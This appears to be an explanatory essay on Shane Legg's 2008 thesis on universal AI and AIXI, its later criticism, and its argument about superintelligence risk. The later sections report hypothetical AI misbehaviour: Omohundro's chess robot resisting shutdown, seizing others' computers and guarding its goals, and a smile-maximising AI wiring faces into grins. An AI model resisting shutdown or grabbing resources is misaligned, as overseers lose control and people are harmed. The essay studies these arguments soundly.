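# From Shane Legg's Lugano thesis "Machine Super Intelligence" to the founding of DeepMind

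## Background: Shane Legg, IDSIA and the theory of universal artificial intelligence

Shane Legg is a computer scientist from New Zealand who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Two years earlier, he had completed a doctorate at the University of Lugano in Switzerland with a thesis titled *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). It is about universal artificial intelligence, the mathematical study of agents with unlimited computing power that learn to act well in any computable environment. Most of the thesis consists of definitions, theorems and a few experiments. In the last chapter, Legg asks whether building intelligent machines is a good idea and ends with a warning.

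Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (Legg writes "super intelligence") means a machine far more capable than people across a wide range of goals and environments. Legg suggested the term AGI and spent his doctorate on a mathematical model of superintelligence. When Google DeepMind set up the DeepMind Institute in 2026, he signed its opening essay on the implications of AGI with Hassabis and James Manyika.

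### From New Zealand to Lugano and London

Legg went to school in Rotorua, took a first degree at Waikato University and then a master's at the University of Auckland under the mathematician Cristian Calude, according to Internet-in-a-Box's *Shane Legg*, a copy of the Wikipedia entry. His 1997 master's thesis, "Solomonoff Induction", was named after the theory of prediction that his Lugano thesis would build on a decade later. A reader in the forum thread *Shane Legg's Thesis* recommended the master's thesis as one of the best introductions to the subject online. Legg therefore already knew half of the theory of universal artificial intelligence when he arrived in Switzerland.

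In between, Legg worked in industry for several years. In an undated interview on a fan wiki, Fandom's *Scenario*, he says he worked as a database programmer for two and a half years and firmly concluded that regular office work was not for him, but this is weak evidence. A better source is the biography that accompanied a talk in Oxford in March 2010, Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010). According to the biography, he worked as a software engineer, mostly for American companies specialising in artificial intelligence, and went back to university in 2003.

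Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, was one of Legg's employers in those years. Around 2002 Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI with broad, human-level abilities. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, so he emailed friends for ideas and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but preferred it to "strong AI", which makes every existing system sound weak and already had another meaning in philosophy. He used it as the book's title and spread it from there. Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 article on future technology. Goertzel wrote his account in 2011, before Google bought DeepMind and made Legg well known, and told the same story in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), so there is little reason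 to doubt it.

Few people in academic AI wanted to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), then a new term. A speaker in the futurist periodical Terasem Journals in 2007 counted it as progress that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at an AI conference were now interested in talking about human-level general intelligence. That is an enthusiast's estimate, not a survey result, but Legg's remarks also suggest that interest was limited. In the preface, Legg describes AGI as the interest of "a community" and concedes that the theory at the centre of the thesis "is not widely known in academic circles". He writes that only a handful of researchers worked on defining and measuring machine intelligence, "mostly in obscurity", and thanks the Swiss National Science Foundation for funding blue-sky research that many funders would not support.

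That money supported Legg for about four years at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA), near Lugano. Marcus Hutter, who invented the theory, supervised him, and Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA and the Technical University of Munich was co-advisor. Legg thanks Alex Graves, Tom Schaul and Daan Wierstra, among other colleagues. He defended the thesis on 17 June 2008. USI's notice of the defence, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), lists the committee members as Hutter, Schmidhuber, two professors from Lugano and Marco Wiering of Utrecht.

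The preface credits the core theory to Hutter. Legg claims credit for the survey of definitions of intelligence, the classification of environments, the particular form of the intelligence measure and the main results on the limits of prediction. He writes that the concluding discussion, which deals with danger, "is my own" and had not appeared before.

After the defence, Legg won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize, according to the Oxford Martin School biography. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was where Eliezer Yudkowsky pursued Friendly AI, the design of an AI whose goals stay good for humanity however capable it becomes. Legg also won a Swiss grant for postdoctoral research, and by March 2010 he held a post in computational neuroscience at University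 College London's Gatsby Unit, where he and Hassabis met.

### Predicting a sequence

Universal AI starts from a problem about prediction. Suppose someone shows you the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and asks what comes next. The obvious answer is 9, but the formula $2n-1+(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$ fits the same four numbers and gives 33. The preference for 9 must therefore come from something other than the data.

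Legg traces the answer to two old principles. The Greek philosopher Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the data. William of Ockham, a medieval friar, gave the advice now called Occam's razor, which is to treat the simplest of those hypotheses as the most likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, can combine the two, but it requires a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence has come in. Statisticians have long argued about these starting probabilities, called priors.

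In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every computable hypothesis at once. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. Feed it a program made of random coin flips. The prior probability of a string of bits is the chance that the machine's output begins with that string:

$$M(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

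Here $x$ is the string, $U$ is the machine, $p$ is a program, $U(p)=x*$ means that the output of $p$ begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. The factor $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the chance that coin flips produce exactly the bits of $p$, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. No valid program is the beginning of another valid program, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. The predicted probability that a 0 follows $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x0$, divided by the total weight of those whose output begins with $x$.

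Legg's example is a line of C code that prints 1s forever. It takes 28 characters, or 224 bits at eight bits a character. A program that prints the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. If C is the reference machine, this numerical form of Occam's razor therefore gives the first program at least $2^{2016}$ times the weight of the second before anyone has seen a digit.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written $K$, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Changing the universal machine changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a program of fixed length. Mathematicians call this invariance.

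Solomonoff also proved that the method works. Suppose that some computable process $\mu$ generates the bits. At each step, take the gap between the predicted probability and the true one, square it, and average over the sequences that $\mu$ might produce. Over the whole infinite sequence these errors add up to at most

$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

For a process that takes 100 bits to describe, the total never reaches 35. Legg remarks that the predictor would be "the ultimate all purpose universal predictor" if it were computable, but it is not. Finding the shortest program for a string would require knowing which short programs eventually stop, and Turing proved that no general method can determine this.

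### From prediction to action

Solomonoff's theory covers prediction, in which the predictor only observes events. A chess player has to forecast the opponent's moves and also make moves that change what happens next. In the late 1990s Hutter extended the theory to this case using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions to take from the rewards it receives in an environment.

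In this set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. In cycle $t$ the agent sends an action $a_t$, and the environment sends back a percept $x_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The agent's only aim is to collect reward. Legg points out that, with a little imagination, chess, landing an aeroplane and writing a prize-winning novel all fit this scheme.

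"As much reward as possible" is ambiguous, because rewards arrive at different times. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 per cycle with one that averages 0.1 while exploring for 90 cycles and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first has earned 50 and the second 19; after 1,000 the first has earned 500 and the second 919. The theory uses discount factors to specify how much a reward counts at each future time. If each cycle of delay multiplies a reward's value by a constant $\alpha$, the second agent does better only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.991.

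If the agent knew the true environment, the best action would follow from a brute-force search through all possible futures. It does not know. Hutter's step was to put a weighted mixture of all computable environments in the place of the true one, much as Solomonoff had done for sequences. The result is AIXI, whose name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), the symbol for the mixture. In slightly simplified notation, its action in cycle $t$ is

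$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\ \lim_{m\to\infty}\ \sum_{x_t}\ \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{x_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \big[\gamma_t r_t + \cdots + \gamma_m r_m\big]\ \xi\big(x_{t:m} \mid ax_{<t},\, a_{t:m}\big)$$

where the mixture is

$$\xi\big(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}\big) := \sum_{\nu \in E} 2^{-K(\nu)}\ \nu\big(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}\big)$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $a_t$ and $x_t$ are the action and the percept in cycle $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward inside that percept.
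- $ax_{<t}$ is the history, that is, all actions and percepts before cycle $t$; $a_{t:m}$ and $x_{t:m}$ are the actions and percepts from cycle $t$ to cycle $m$, and $a_{1:n}$ and $x_{1:n}$ those from cycle 1 to cycle $n$.
- $m$ is how far ahead the search runs, and the limit lets it run without end.
- $\gamma_t$ is the discount factor for rewards in cycle $t$.
- $E$ is the set of all environments in the theory (roughly, every one that a program can describe), and $\nu$ is one of them. $\nu(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$ is the probability that it returns those percepts in answer to those actions.
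- $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$.
- $\xi(x_{t:m} \mid ax_{<t}, a_{t:m})$ is the mixture's probability for the coming percepts, given the history and the planned actions.
- "arg max" picks the action with the highest value. Each "max" assumes that the agent will also choose the best action later, and each sum averages over what the environment might do in reply.

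The long formula is easier to read from the inside out. It adds up the discounted rewards in a complete future, multiplies the total by that future's probability, and works backwards through the alternating choices and replies to the action due now.

### A toy case

AIXI assigns weights to infinitely many environments, but two are enough to show how this works. Suppose the first takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 5. Their weights are $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-5} = 1/32$. Dividing each by the total, 5/32, gives 0.8 and 0.2. The agent has two possible actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and action B gives 0.5 in both.

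If the agent looks one cycle ahead, A is worth $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$ and B is worth 0.5, so it picks A. If it then receives an observation that could not occur in the first environment, the first environment's weight falls to 0 and the second's rises to 1.

| | Weight of first environment | Weight of second environment | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | A |
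| After the observation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | B |

The agent would also switch to B on weaker evidence. If the observation had a probability of 0.1 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second, the weights would move to about 0.31 and 0.69, and A would then be worth about 0.31.

A's reward reveals which environment is the real one, while B gives 0.5 either way and reveals nothing. Over two cycles without discounting, starting with A is worth $0.8 + (0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5) = 1.7$, because the agent can switch to B if A gives nothing. Starting with B is worth at most 1.3. The formula already includes the value of this information, so the agent needs no separate instruction to explore.

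### The claims for AIXI

In the abstract of the thesis, Legg writes that the behaviour of Hutter's agent, AIXI, converges to optimal wherever a general agent can achieve this, and that the agent is Pareto optimal. He calls these the strongest known results for a completely general-purpose agent, and therefore treats AIXI as a theoretical model of a superintelligent machine.

The convergence claim has to be qualified because no agent can learn to perform optimally in every environment. Legg borrows an example from Hutter with two unmarked doors. One leads to "heaven", with plentiful reward forever, and the other to "hell", with none, and there is no way back. An agent that must learn by experience finds out which door is which only after choosing. If the doors are swapped, the agent that was right before is now wrong, so no single agent can be optimal in both worlds. The theorem therefore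 says that if some agent (or sequence of agents) converges to the best possible performance in every environment in a class, the universal agent built on a mixture over that class does too. Legg's own contribution was to work out which familiar classes meet this condition. Many do, including sequence prediction and the better-behaved kinds of Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

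The theorem sets no limit on how long convergence takes. Suppose there are 1,024 buttons, one of which pays 1 whenever the agent presses it. Specifying the right button takes about 10 bits, but any agent has to try them one by one and will press around 500 wrong buttons on average. The number of errors therefore grows with 2 raised to the complexity of the environment, whereas in passive prediction it grows with the complexity itself. Legg calls the lack of good speed results "a significant weakness in the theory".

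Pareto optimality means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. This is a weaker property than it sounds, because *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that many agents beat AIXI in the one environment people care about by starting with knowledge of the Earth. Nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, even though Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI at tasks unrelated to driving.

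And nobody can build the thing. AIXI inherits the uncomputable $K$ from Solomonoff and adds an endless search on top. In 2008 Legg reported that attempts to scale it down had yet to produce an algorithm that mainstream researchers had adopted, and that the theory had served mainly as a tool for studying superintelligence on paper. (He devotes a chapter to what computable predictors can and cannot do, which later fed his views on safety.)

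Legg and Hutter also turned the theory into a measure of intelligence, which scores an agent $\pi$ by the total reward $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ it can expect in each computable environment $\mu$ whose rewards add up to at most 1, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

### The 2015 criticism

Seven years after the defence, Hutter, who invented the theory, helped to undermine much of this. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter describe their results as "entirely negative". The first is that Pareto optimality is trivial here, because every policy has it, including one that does nothing.

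The proof compares any policy, however foolish, with a rival that is supposed to beat it. If the two differ in a way that affects reward, at some first moment they choose different actions. One can then construct an environment that replays the history up to that moment and gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the foolish policy's action, and 0 forever otherwise. A program can describe this environment, so it belongs to the class, and in it the rival earns less reward. Every policy has "buddy environments" of this kind, so no policy dominates another. Hutter's theorem about AIXI remains true, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

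Their second result is that the choice of universal machine, which hardly matters for prediction because of invariance, can matter completely for an acting agent. In the toy case, if a different machine describes the first environment in 5 bits and the second in 3, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, and an agent that looks one cycle ahead now starts with B. B gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments, so the agent cannot learn from it which environment is real, and the weights never change. The agent predicts the results of its own behaviour perfectly but never finds out that A might have given twice the reward.

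Looking further ahead would rescue this agent, but Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which it does not help. Their "dogmatic prior" puts heavy weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. While the agent obeys, no observation can count against this belief, because only deviating would test it. With the threshold set at 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the agent holds a 99% belief in the threat and expects less than 0.01 from deviating, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. It will then follow even a policy that gets only one bit in three right in a prediction task, which is worse than tossing a coin. The intelligence measure also depends on the choice of machine. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when measured with another, and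 some machines give a score close to the maximum to an agent that does nothing.

Leike and Hutter concede that such a machine is an unnatural choice, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the two machines can simulate each other with few extra bits does not obviously help. The dogmatic machine in this example needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, and the number needed in the other direction stays modest if the fixed policy is simple. What counts as few bits also depends on a reference machine, which someone has to choose.

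The convergence theorem still holds, but it covers less than the wording of Legg's abstract suggests. It applies only to agents built for a class of environments in which convergence is possible. The class of all computable environments is not one of these, as the two doors show, so the theorem does not apply to AIXI. It does apply to an agent with a mixture over ergodic Markov decision processes, roughly those in which no mistake is permanent, provided that the agent's effective horizon keeps growing. AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it actually takes. Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI may remain a "gold standard" for AI, but only as a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine. Hutter kept working on universal AI, and *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* records his move to DeepMind in 2019 and a new textbook on the subject in 2024.

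In their view, AIXI does not explore enough. It starts exploiting its beliefs too early and so keeps its initial biases. Tor Lattimore designed a modified agent in 2013, called BayesExp, which explores in bursts and approaches optimal reward on average in every computable environment, whichever machine defines the prior. But it must keep trying actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

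## What the thesis argued about the danger of superintelligence

The last chapter of the thesis, "Discussion", is fourteen pages long, and Legg raises danger only in the final three. He spends most of the rest persuading readers to take superintelligence seriously. He writes that superintelligent machines were "almost taboo" among researchers, and he blames the field's history. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. Such machines did not arrive, funders cut their grants, and talk of human-level AI became an embarrassment.

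Legg's own claim is more cautious than Simon's. He does not try to show that superintelligence will arrive, or when. He argues that nobody can rule it out, and that this is reason enough to prepare. The argument has five premises:

1. Machines more intelligent than people are physically possible.
2. Several routes might lead to one, and none is certain to fail.
3. Once a machine shows general intelligence, people will soon build a much larger one.
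4. The effects would be immense, for good or ill.
5. Ethical thinking moves more slowly than technology.

He concludes that people should start preparing early, even if the probability is small.

### Brains and wires

Legg begins by dismissing as myths the beliefs that machines are strictly logical, do only what programmers tell them, and cannot surpass their makers. By 2008 programs had found engineering designs their programmers had never thought of, and could play chess and backgammon better than any human. In 2007 researchers solved checkers, so a computer could play a provably perfect game. Some people believe the brain has an extra ingredient that no machine could have, perhaps a non-physical consciousness. Legg calls this a form of vitalism and compares it to the older habit of crediting God or magic with whatever science could not yet explain.

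Legg argues that if the brain is a machine, it is unlikely to be the best one possible. It weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time could draw 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. He also compares an axon, the fibre that carries signals between nerve cells, with a wire on a microchip.

| | Axon | Chip wire in 2008 | Legg's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | about 1 micrometre | 45 nanometres | 20 times thinner |
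| Signal speed | up to 75 metres per second | 300 million metres per second | 4 million times faster |
| Frequency | a few hundred hertz at most | 4 billion hertz | 20 million times higher |

The middle column gives the speed of light in a vacuum, which a signal in a chip does not reach, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. A better objection is that the table compares parts, while what a brain does depends on how its parts work together. Every office computer in 2008 had wires like these, and none was intelligent, because fast wires do not supply the design.

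Legg partly anticipates this. He infers from the table only that axons leave room for improvement by a few orders of magnitude, and he admits that building a better machine might be beyond human ability. He needs to assume only that evolution, working with slow cells and very little power, did not happen to reach the physical maximum, and it would be odd if it had. He points out that machines already fly higher and move faster than any animal, and he sees no reason why intelligence should be an exception.

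### Three routes to an intelligent machine

The route closest to the rest of the thesis starts from AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, and scales it down to something a computer can run. Legg lists several attempts, including some of his own, and judges that none came close to the power of the original. His results on prediction explain part of the difficulty. No program can learn to predict every computable sequence, and even one that handled all sequences up to some moderate complexity would have to be very complex itself. Mathematicians trying to analyse such programs would run into Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what any formal system can prove. Many of these obstacles disappear for sequences that a computer can generate within a limited time. Legg therefore hoped for an efficient method of predicting those sequences, but nobody knew how best to characterise them.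 Work on approximating AIXI continued. A 2009 Upcoming listing for a talk by Legg includes MC-AIXI, "a computable approximation of AIXI", and ends with the same question as the thesis, whether building such a machine is a good idea.

Legg writes more about simulating the brain. He concedes that no instrument could watch a sizeable piece of brain in enough detail, and that stained slices of brain tissue look like "an ocean of tangled spaghetti". But researchers do not need to understand the whole brain to simulate it. If they reproduce the basic units faithfully and connect them correctly, the larger behaviour should follow.

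The neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain that handles vision, language and planning, has much the same six layers everywhere, which suggests that it applies one learning method to many kinds of input. Legg cites an experiment in which researchers altered a ferret's brain at birth so that the visual region received signals from the ears and the auditory region received signals from the eyes. Each region learned to process the signals it received.

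To estimate the computing power required, he multiplies the number of synapses (the connections between nerve cells) in the human cortex by the rate at which neurons can fire:

$$10^{14}\ \text{synapses} \times 100\ \text{firings per second} = 10^{16}\ \text{operations per second}$$

IBM's Roadrunner, the fastest computer of 2008, ran at $10^{15}$ operations per second. Legg expected machines capable of $10^{16}$ within a few years and thought that, if the estimate was 100 times too low, reaching $10^{18}$ would take ten years. His hardware forecasts were nearly right. Japan's K computer passed $10^{16}$ in 2011, and America's Frontier passed $10^{18}$ in 2022, about four years later than he had allowed.

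The weak point is the estimate itself. It counts only one operation per synapse each time a neuron fires, leaving out everything else in the cell, and is based on every neuron firing 100 times a second without pause. Legg reports that molecular neuroscientists thought the true figure was much higher and that some theoretical neuroscientists thought it was lower. The best simulation he could cite, by an IBM group, ran 8 million neurons and 50 billion synapses at a seventh of real speed. By his own figures, a human cortex has 2,000 times as many synapses, so simulating one in real time would take roughly 14,000 times the computing power.

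Artificial evolution is the last route Legg describes. Natural evolution took about 4 billion years and an entire planet to produce intelligence, but Legg thinks programmers could take several shortcuts. About 3 billion of those years passed before multicellular life appeared, a stage programmers could skip by using virtual bodies. They could also select for intelligence directly, whereas natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, which intelligence only sometimes helps to do. He proposes scoring candidates with the universal intelligence measure from earlier in the thesis, starting with trivial problems and slowly adding harder ones.

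He acknowledges several difficulties. Nobody knew whether the measure would work as a score, or whether to evolve neural networks or ordinary programs. Populations under strong selection also tend to collapse into near-copies of one successful individual, after which progress stops. As remedies, he suggests starting from a model of the neocortex and letting evolution tune it, and recruiting volunteers' computers, as the search for extraterrestrial intelligence had done to collect more than 2 million years of computer time.

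The AI systems of the 2020s came from large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, not from any of these routes. Legg mentions neural networks as a theoretical approach only in part of a sentence, which lists techniques that might "suddenly advance in a dramatic way". His premise has still held up better than his evidence for it, because it needed only one route to work, and neural networks have gone further than the routes he discussed for pages.

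In 2008, though, a critic could fairly have said that "not certain to fail" is a very low bar. Plenty of unlikely technologies clear it. Legg's conclusion requires "at least a small probability" in the foreseeable future, and the chapter contains no number for any of the routes. (He did put dates on his expectations elsewhere.)

### From the first success to an explosion

Legg's most confident claim is that soon after the first credible demonstration of general intelligence, someone would "for sure" build a much larger and more powerful machine. He does not argue for this, but his earlier remarks suggest a reason: hardware is for sale, and a few billion dollars would buy far more of it than any laboratory then had.

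He says this would lead to what the British statistician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

Legg here conflates Good's intelligence explosion, in which the machine does the designing, with people buying a bigger computer for a design that already works. Good (1962) remarks that a "selfish" machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggests letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

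Both processes could be slower than Legg implies. If intelligence needs the world's fastest computer, the first intelligent machine will already be running on it, and nobody will be able to buy one ten times larger the next month. At the pace Legg assumed for supercomputers in his own arithmetic for brain simulation, a tenfold increase takes about three years.

Good's explosion also depends on how much each redesign improves the machine. Suppose the first redesign improves it by 10 points and each later one by half as much as the one before. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which never add up to more than 20. If each redesign instead gains more than the last, the total has no limit. Good's reasoning shows that a better designer can produce a better design, but not how much better. His definition also compares the machine with any single person, but designing a modern computer takes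 whole industries.

A few months after Legg's defence, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online how far AIs would be able to improve their own capabilities. Hanson doubted that one system could race ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky, a leading believer in an intelligence explosion, still considered the question open five years later. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns on "cognitive reinvestment", so that people could test the curves against history.

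Legg expected someone to demonstrate general intelligence before anyone built a much larger machine. Instead, companies spent billions of dollars on ever larger systems while experts still disagreed about whether any of them had general intelligence.

### Why the effects would be immense

Legg argues that people dominate the Earth through intelligence, since many animals are bigger, stronger or faster. Something much more intelligent than people would therefore be "a source of enormous power". Yudkowsky makes the same case at greater length in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He complains that the word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein, when they should think of what separates humans from mice. This leads them to say that intelligence is no match for a gun or for money, overlooking that both are products of human intelligence.

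The obvious reply is that no single mind invented guns or money. People living 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no such power, because the knowledge took thousands of generations to build up. A brilliant machine without access to that knowledge, or to factories and helpers, might not do very much. Legg partly answers this earlier, in the discussion of brains, where he argues that one machine can copy its knowledge directly to another, so education becomes obsolete. This addresses the slow spread of learning, but not how a machine would get hold of factories.

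Legg's definition also makes any superintelligent machine powerful. Such a machine, he writes, could "by definition" achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. People would still have to find out whether a particular program fits that definition once it has to act in the real world and against opposition.

### Why start early

Legg's last premise is that societies usually think about the ethics of a technology after it has arrived. He observes that people debated racial and gender equality for centuries, and that many parts of the world still do not accept either. Questions about superintelligence will probably be harder, so people who wait to consider them until it seems close will have started too late.

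The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned of something similar in 1960, in *Some moral and technical consequences of automation*. He wrote that human understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance, because criticism may come "long after it is relevant", just as a driver who reacts too slowly may already have hit the wall. Wiener was thinking of faster machines and shorter delays than Legg was. His warning applies while the machine is running, whereas Legg's applies to the decades before anyone builds it.

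Legg's historical example does not quite prove his point. Equality took centuries partly because powerful people gained from inequality, and starting the debate earlier would not have changed that. If moral questions take centuries, a head start of twenty or thirty years would not settle them. Still, some technical and political preparation takes only years, and the advice to start early is sound for that work.

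The conclusion is at bottom a comparison of costs and benefits. Let $p$ be the probability that superintelligence arrives in the foreseeable future, $d$ the amount by which early preparation lowers the chance of disaster if it does, $L$ the loss in a disaster and $C$ the cost of preparing. Preparing is worthwhile if

$$p \cdot d \cdot L > C$$

If $p$ and $d$ are both 1%, the loss has to be more than 10,000 times the cost. The loss of civilisation easily meets that condition when the cost is a few researchers' salaries. Legg argues that $p$ is above zero and that $L$ is enormous, but he assumes without argument that $d$ is large enough to matter. To judge that, a reader would need some idea of what might go wrong and how work begun in 2008 could prevent it.

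### Whom the chapter credits

Legg first names the Singularity Institute (SIAI) among those already working on the problem, calling it perhaps "the premier organisation" for the safe and beneficial development of powerful AI. As a sign that the subject was gaining respect, he lists eight speakers at its 2007 conference, including the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He also names three people who had spoken or written about the dangers: Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems; Nick Bostrom, the director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society.

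Legg devotes a few sentences to Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's main researcher. He says that Yudkowsky had written several documents on safety and on how to develop "Friendly AI", and adds, apparently as a simple caution to an academic committee, that none of them had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal.

The thesis's bibliography includes Good's 1965 article but nothing by Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Joy or Rees. The thesis says that these people worried about AI, but not what they thought would happen. Little had been written about the danger. In a draft of his chapter for the Bostrom and Cirkovic book, Yudkowsky (2006) says that he had found no major works on the topic to cite. But *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) had already listed machine intelligence among the technologies that could determine whether humanity has a future.

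### The missing mechanism

Legg writes that machine intelligence could bring unprecedented wealth if people use it "constructively and safely", and "some kind of a nightmare scenario" if they don't. He remarks that science fiction is full of such scenarios because machines make convenient villains, but he doesn't describe one himself.

Legg comes closest to explaining the danger in the closing paragraph. Lord Acton wrote that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Legg finds this too pessimistic and says that power is neither good nor evil but "amplifies intention". He does not say whether he means the intention of the machine's owner or of the machine itself. If he means the owner's, the danger is that a bad person or government gets the machine. The other reading needs an explanation of how a machine that people built for their own purposes would come to intend harm.

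Good had been more explicit. A Gizmodo article on Good points out that writers who quote the 1965 passage usually cut its last sentence short. Legg also does this, quoting Good's claim that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make but leaving out the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good (1959) had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

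Three months before Legg's defence, the American researcher Steve Omohundro explained at an AGI conference in Memphis how a machine could become dangerous without being given any wish to hurt people. His example, in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he says, it will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". A robot that has been switched off plays no more chess, so a robot able to work this out has a reason to prevent it. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and energy, even if they belong to someone else, because they would help it play more or better chess. It has a reason to improve its own software, because an improvement helps in every later game, and to protect its goal from change, because a future version that preferred checkers would play less chess.

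Omohundro supports this with a theorem from economics. An agent whose choices do not fit any consistent scale of value will sometimes give up resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself has reason to remove such faults, and ends up pursuing one consistent set of goals as efficiently as it can. He allows for exceptions, such as a machine that might deliberately add a taste for revenge to its goals to deter attackers.

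Omohundro's conclusion depends on his definition of an intelligent system as one that takes whichever actions in the world are most likely to achieve its goal. An ordinary chess program considers only moves on a board and has no representation of being unplugged. Omohundro shows that a machine that does represent this has a reason to resist, but not that this reason outweighs all others. Despite these limits, his argument explains how a harmless goal could lead to harmful behaviour without malicious intent, which Legg's chapter does not.

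Yudkowsky asks how a machine would end up with the wrong goal in the first place. In the draft chapter, he uses the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the assumption that an AI will do something because it could. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it will do so only if it has a motive. One of his examples is the argument that people should not build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity. The philosopher Colin Allen, replying to Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the same objection applies to confident predictions of utopia as much as to predictions of doom. Legg avoids the fallacy because he says only what machine intelligence "could" bring, but he doesn't say what motive a machine would have.

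Yudkowsky points to mistakes by the builders. They may misunderstand their own program, which he calls technical failure, or succeed in building something that was never worth having, which he calls philosophical failure. His August 2008 blog post *Magical Categories* illustrates technical failure with a story that he warns may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the forest ones on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

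Yudkowsky criticises a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to make that happiness their goal. Pictures of smiling people fit both the rule "human smiles" and the rule "anything shaped like a smile", and a superintelligence could satisfy the second by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would never confuse the two. Yudkowsky replies that confusion is not the only problem, because a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile might still wire people's faces into a permanent grin. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so its builders would see nothing wrong.

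In this light, two of Legg's routes to machine intelligence look dangerous in themselves. He recommends brain simulation partly because it can work even if nobody understands the result. In the published chapter, Yudkowsky describes a path to catastrophe in which researchers assemble working pieces "with no deep understanding of how the combined system works" and trust that it will be friendly. Legg's artificial evolution selects for intelligence, and his score doesn't measure how the selected agents use it. He discusses both routes as engineering and does not return to them when he asks whether building intelligent machines is a good idea.

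### What AIXI adds to the argument

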